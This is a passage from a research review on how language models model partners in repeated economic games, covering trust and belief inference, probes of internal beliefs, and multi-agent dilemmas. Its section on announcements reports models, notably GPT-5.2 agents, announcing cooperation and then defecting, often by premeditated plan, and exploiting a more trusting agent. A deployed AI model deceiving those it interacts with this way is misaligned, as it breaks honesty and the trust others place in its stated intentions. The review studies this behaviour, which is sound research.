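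Yue and colleagues print ten sample matches between Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. Gemini always opened by cooperating. In five matches DeepSeek did too, and neither ever defected. In the other five DeepSeek opened by defecting, and the two never cooperated in the same round afterwards, although DeepSeek tried cooperating again in four of them. In three of those four, Gemini kept defecting to the end. It might have concluded that DeepSeek was untrustworthy, or it might have followed a rule like grim trigger without judging DeepSeek at all. The prompt allowed only COOPERATE or DEFECT as an answer, so the records don't show which.

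Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify the strategies behind language models' moves in repeated games. They trained a separate program on artificial games played by four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They then used the program to label the play of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. Because the program labels the language model's own play, their "strategy recognition" does not test whether the model recognises its partner's strategy.

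The language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, and the models tended to defect towards the end. The strategy labels are less certain, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four strategies equally well. The paper is also inconsistent about which move is cooperative. Its payoff table gives each player 6 points if both choose option A and 2 if both choose option B, which makes A the cooperative move. Yet the text describes A as defection, which would be right only if the numbers were penalties.

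Huynh and colleagues also multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or by 10. This leaves each player's best reply unchanged, but the models' rate of cooperation changed. It could have changed without a change in preferences, because in a softmax rule multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying the choice precision by ten. If defecting is worth 4 points more than cooperating in the original game and the precision is 1/3, a player defects 79% of the time. The same player defects 53% of the time when the payoffs are a tenth as large, and almost always when they are ten times as large.

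Assigning a character to a model can also change how it plays, but not in every model. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, including a vengeful young man and a forgiving woman whose clients had cheated her. Four small open models played each character for 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, in Portuguese. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most games, so the character usually didn't change how they played.

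"Analytical" characters were the most likely to exploit their partner. But only two of the 20 characters are in that group, and the study's 160 games are only enough for one per combination of character, model and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

### What a model expects of a stranger

An investor's first move depends on his prior over trustees. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated this prior for 20 models by feeding each model's predictions back to it:

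1. The model sees five past exchanges, in which investors sent 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, the experimenter tripled the money, and trustees returned some of it.
2. It predicts what fraction the next trustee will return.
3. A program creates five new exchanges in which trustees return each dollar with that probability, and the model predicts again.

Five exchanges give the model limited information, so each new prediction shifts slightly towards the model's own assumptions. Over 30 repetitions, the starting data lose their influence. Yan and colleagues ran this process 270 times per model.

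GPT-4.1's predictions of how much trustees return came closest to the human data, in which trustees return 37.2% of the tripled money on average, or about $1.12 for each dollar sent. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks, consistent with two kinds of trustee.

The similarity between GPT-4.1 and people is hard to interpret. The human figures come from Johnson and Mislin's collection of experiments, and their standard deviation of 0.114 probably measures variation between the experiments' averages rather than between individual trustees. Most of Berg and colleagues' trustees returned either almost nothing or more than the investor had sent, so a prior with two peaks may describe real trustees better than GPT-4.1's does. GPT-4.1 may also be repeating published averages from its training text, especially since it was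 prompted to imagine being a behavioural economist.

The method recovers the exact prior only if the model answers by drawing at random from its updated belief. If the model reports the mean of that belief instead, the method recovers the right mean but too narrow a spread. For a prior as wide as the human figures, the standard deviation would be about a third too small.

Yan and colleagues also varied how they described the investor to GPT-4.1. The model expected a trustee to return about 45% of the money to an investor described as kind and competent, but only 18% to one described as neither. On a $10 investment, those are returns of $13.40 and $5.50. Kindness affected the expected return much more than competence did. The description alone therefore changed whether GPT-4.1 expected the investor to make a profit, before any play had taken place.

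### Inferring the partner from play

To test whether a model can infer its opponent's type, researchers need an opponent whose type they know. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two actions and randomly chosen payoffs. In some games the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out from past moves which one it faced.

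Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking for them in words and by training a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the opponent's type from the network's internal activity just before it chose. The probe was usually more accurate than the stated answers. When the two types differed only in how often they chose each action, the probe was right more than 75% of the time for the larger models.

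Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in two kinds of round. It sometimes fell almost to chance when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the language model had to work out how that type would play. This last task is closest to what an I-POMDP agent does with an intentional model, because it requires deriving a partner's behaviour from the partner's aims.

Bayes' rule also predicts how far each move should shift a belief. For two types z and z′, an action a should change the logarithm of the odds between them by

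log(π_z(a) / π_z′(a))

where π_z(a) is the probability that type z takes that action. With the reliable trustee and the opportunist from earlier, who repay 90% and 30% of the time, one repayment should raise the log odds of a reliable trustee by 1.10, and one betrayal should lower them by 1.95. These steps are the same size in round ten as in round one.

In early rounds, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount. Later they moved too little, and by round ten the correlation between the models' actual belief changes and the correct ones was less than half its initial value. An investor who updated this way would underreact to a late betrayal. Hula and colleagues' counting rule has a similar effect, because each new return counts for less as the record grows.

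The probe's success does not prove that the model has a belief in the ordinary sense. Sobotka and colleagues found that, for an opponent with a fixed strategy, a simple predictor trained on the list of past moves did nearly as well as the probe, so the network may store little more than a running count. But for opponent types the predictor stayed near chance, so in that case the network had computed more than a count.

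These opponents never reacted to the model, which made the task easier than a real trust game. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used opponents that learn. In its game of hide-and-seek, two players choose between two actions at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and otherwise the hider does. The opponents include programs that reason at known levels. A level-0 program learns how often the other player picks each action, a level-1 program models a level-0 learner, and a level-2 program considers learners at both lower levels.

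The researchers can look up what each program believes in every round and how likely it is to take each action. They also don't have to wonder whether a model is passing up points to be kind, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

The table shows several tests of GPT-5.4. The typical error in the second row is the root mean square error, converted to percentage points.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Task | Result |
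|---|---|---|
| Past moves and the opponent's exact rules | Calculate the opponent's action probabilities | Within 0.001 in 96.3% of cases |
| Past moves only | Report what the opponent expected of GPT-5.4 | Typical error of 16 points, against 11 for always answering 50% |
| Past moves and its own report of the opponent's belief | Choose the better action | Correct in 66.7% of cases |
| Past moves and the opponent's true belief | Choose the better action | Correct in 96.3% of cases |

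GPT-5.4 could carry out nested Bayesian updating when the prompt contained the rules, and it chose well when it was given the opponent's true belief. It had much more trouble inferring that belief from play. Except for the second row, these results come from only 54 decisions in six matches. Xie and colleagues also note that a simple rule could turn the true belief into a good choice, so the last row does not show that GPT-5.4 reasoned about the opponent.

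A model can also learn to play better without learning to predict its opponent's moves. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lost about 14 points per 50-round match against the level-2 program, while random play would break even on average. After training on examples of good moves, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. Another version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy, improved in both roles too. But this version's forecasts of the opponent's moves had a typical error of 36 percentage points, compared with 23 for always answering 50%.

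Size did not solve the problem either. Qwen2.5-72B lost more points to the level-2 program than the 3-billion-parameter version did, in both roles.

### From belief to action

An accurate belief helps only if the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to the beliefs their probes found in the model, and it would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play. Acting on its internal beliefs would have closed almost all of the rest.

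Writing these beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices but did not reliably increase their payoffs. The supplied beliefs helped GPT-5.4 much more, perhaps because they were true and because GPT-5.4 could reason before answering. Sobotka and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, required a single-letter answer. Their models also tended to favour one action letter over the other, a bias unrelated to the opponent.

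Asking a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own sometimes helps. Xie and colleagues note that Akata and colleagues found it can improve coordination in repeated games. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 gained nine points per match as hider when it first had to describe the opponent's strategy, predict the next move and name its own best reply, but it showed no clear improvement as seeker. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-32B did much worse against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, losing an extra 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider.

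Llama may also fall short of the best reply because it gives weight to the opponent's points, which the prompt lists next to its own. A model that did so would sometimes choose an action that looks like a mistake. The prompt does instruct every player to maximise its own points, and the letter bias suggests that some choices are errors, but the payoff gap alone cannot show whether Llama chose an action by error or by preference.

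### Announcements and exploitation

Language models usually talk to their partners as well as act, and what they announce may be false. Shi and colleagues put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 into groups of five for ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then chose its action after seeing all the announcements. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

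No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups made up of a single model, Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another. GPT-5.2 broke 15% to 97% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Llama broke 10% to 99%.

Agents sometimes broke their announcements harmlessly, by cooperating more than they had said they would. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill. Each does best in a single round by ordering the expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke almost every announcement. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, earning 2.00 points each, while Llama agents did the opposite and earned 2.99.

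Mixed groups were less harmless. A single Llama agent among four agents of another model earned much less than they did.

| The other four agents | Llama's average payoff | Average payoff of the others | Implied share of cheap meals ordered by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% |

The last column follows from the payoffs, assuming the other four always order the expensive meal. Under that assumption, Llama loses 3.8 points each time it orders the cheap meal, and each of the others gains 1.2. In both groups, Llama's loss and the others' gain imply the same share of cheap orders, which is consistent with the assumption.

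Llama announced first in these games. When it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcements, it did even worse. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama saw after each one what the others had actually ordered. Either it did not learn what kind of partners it had, or it learned and kept ordering cheap meals anyway.

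The trust ratings don't measure expected kindness. When a Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, all of them ordered expensive meals in every round. At first they announced cheap meals, but by round three they announced their orders truthfully. Their trust ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, although nobody's orders or earnings changed.

Shi and colleagues describe most broken announcements as premeditated, more than 90% in some groups, because the agent's private plan already included the break. They caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice. Their procedure also makes the plan and the choice more likely to match, because the prompts for the announcement and the final decision remind the agent of its plan.

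### When the model thinks it is playing itself

Long and Teplica studied a 20-round public goods game in which two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 points to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, with 100 games in each condition. The prompt told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

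In the first study, this changed average contributions by up to 4.2 points out of 10. Except for Llama 4, models told to maximise their own points contributed more when they thought the partner was a copy, and models told to pursue the common good contributed less.

The selfish models' behaviour could make sense. Suppose a player chooses between contributing everything and nothing. As in Meulemans and colleagues' example, it assigns probability s to its partner making the same choice, and otherwise expects the partner to contribute half the time. The player loses 2 points by contributing but raises its expected share of the partner's contribution by 8s points, so contributing increases its expected score if s is above one quarter. This argument cannot explain why the public-spirited models gave less. The models also rarely mentioned playing themselves in their written reasoning, so there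 is little direct evidence that they reasoned this way.

In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who the partner was, and no longer asked for reasoning. The largest difference fell to 1.3 points, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 now usually contributed less when told they were playing themselves. Because they made all three changes at once, the study does not show which mattered.

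In a third study, four real copies of the same model played each other. Public-spirited Claude Sonnet 4 agents contributed up to 2.5 points more when they were told they were playing themselves, which is the opposite of the first study's result.

### Separating aims, beliefs and foresight

Formal models of the partner help most when a low score has several possible causes. Suppose a language model plays the trustee in ten rounds of Ray and colleagues' small trust game, with an investor who stops trusting it for good after one betrayal. If the model keeps the money in round three, it earns 30 then and 20 in each of the remaining seven rounds, or 170 from round three onward. If it repays until round nine and keeps the money only in round ten, it earns 205 over the same rounds. A selfish trustee who understood the investor and looked ahead would therefore repay until the last round. Keeping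 the money in round three suggests a cause other than selfishness alone, and small changes to the prompt could help identify it.

| Why the model might keep the money in round three | What should make it repay |
|---|---|
| It expects the investor to go on trusting it | Stating that he stops after one betrayal |
| It considers only the current round | Listing what each plan earns over all the remaining rounds |
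| It would rather be ahead of the investor than earn more | None of these changes |
| It knows the better plan but favours one of the action names | Renaming or reordering the actions |

Familiar games are a poor test of large language models. Any such model's training data probably includes discussions of tit-for-tat and the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may cooperate because the game resembles those it was trained on. Sobotka and colleagues used random payoffs, which make this less likely.

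When language models play each other, as in the tournament and in Shi and colleagues' groups, the opponents are realistic, but researchers cannot score a model's inferences against a known strategy. Scripted opponents follow a known strategy but may be too simple. Trustees built from Hula and colleagues' types would be better than either, because they respond to the investor and can even coax him, and researchers know their guilt, level and horizon.

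Researchers have fitted I-POMDPs to human players' moves, but none of the experiments described here did so with a language model's moves. Xie and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Sohail and others that fitted other cognitive models to language models' moves, and they warn that a good fit need not reveal how the language model computes its choice. The experiments described here also used language models that have since been replaced, so their exact scores may not hold for current ones.

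Fitting an interactive POMDP could be easier with language models than with people. A human investor makes ten choices, and if he plays again, his memory of the first game affects what he does. Researchers can show a language model the same history hundreds of times and measure directly how often it chooses each investment. They would need to do this with several wordings of the prompt. If the estimated guilt changed as much between wordings as contributions did in Long and Teplica's studies, the estimate would reflect the prompt as much as the model.
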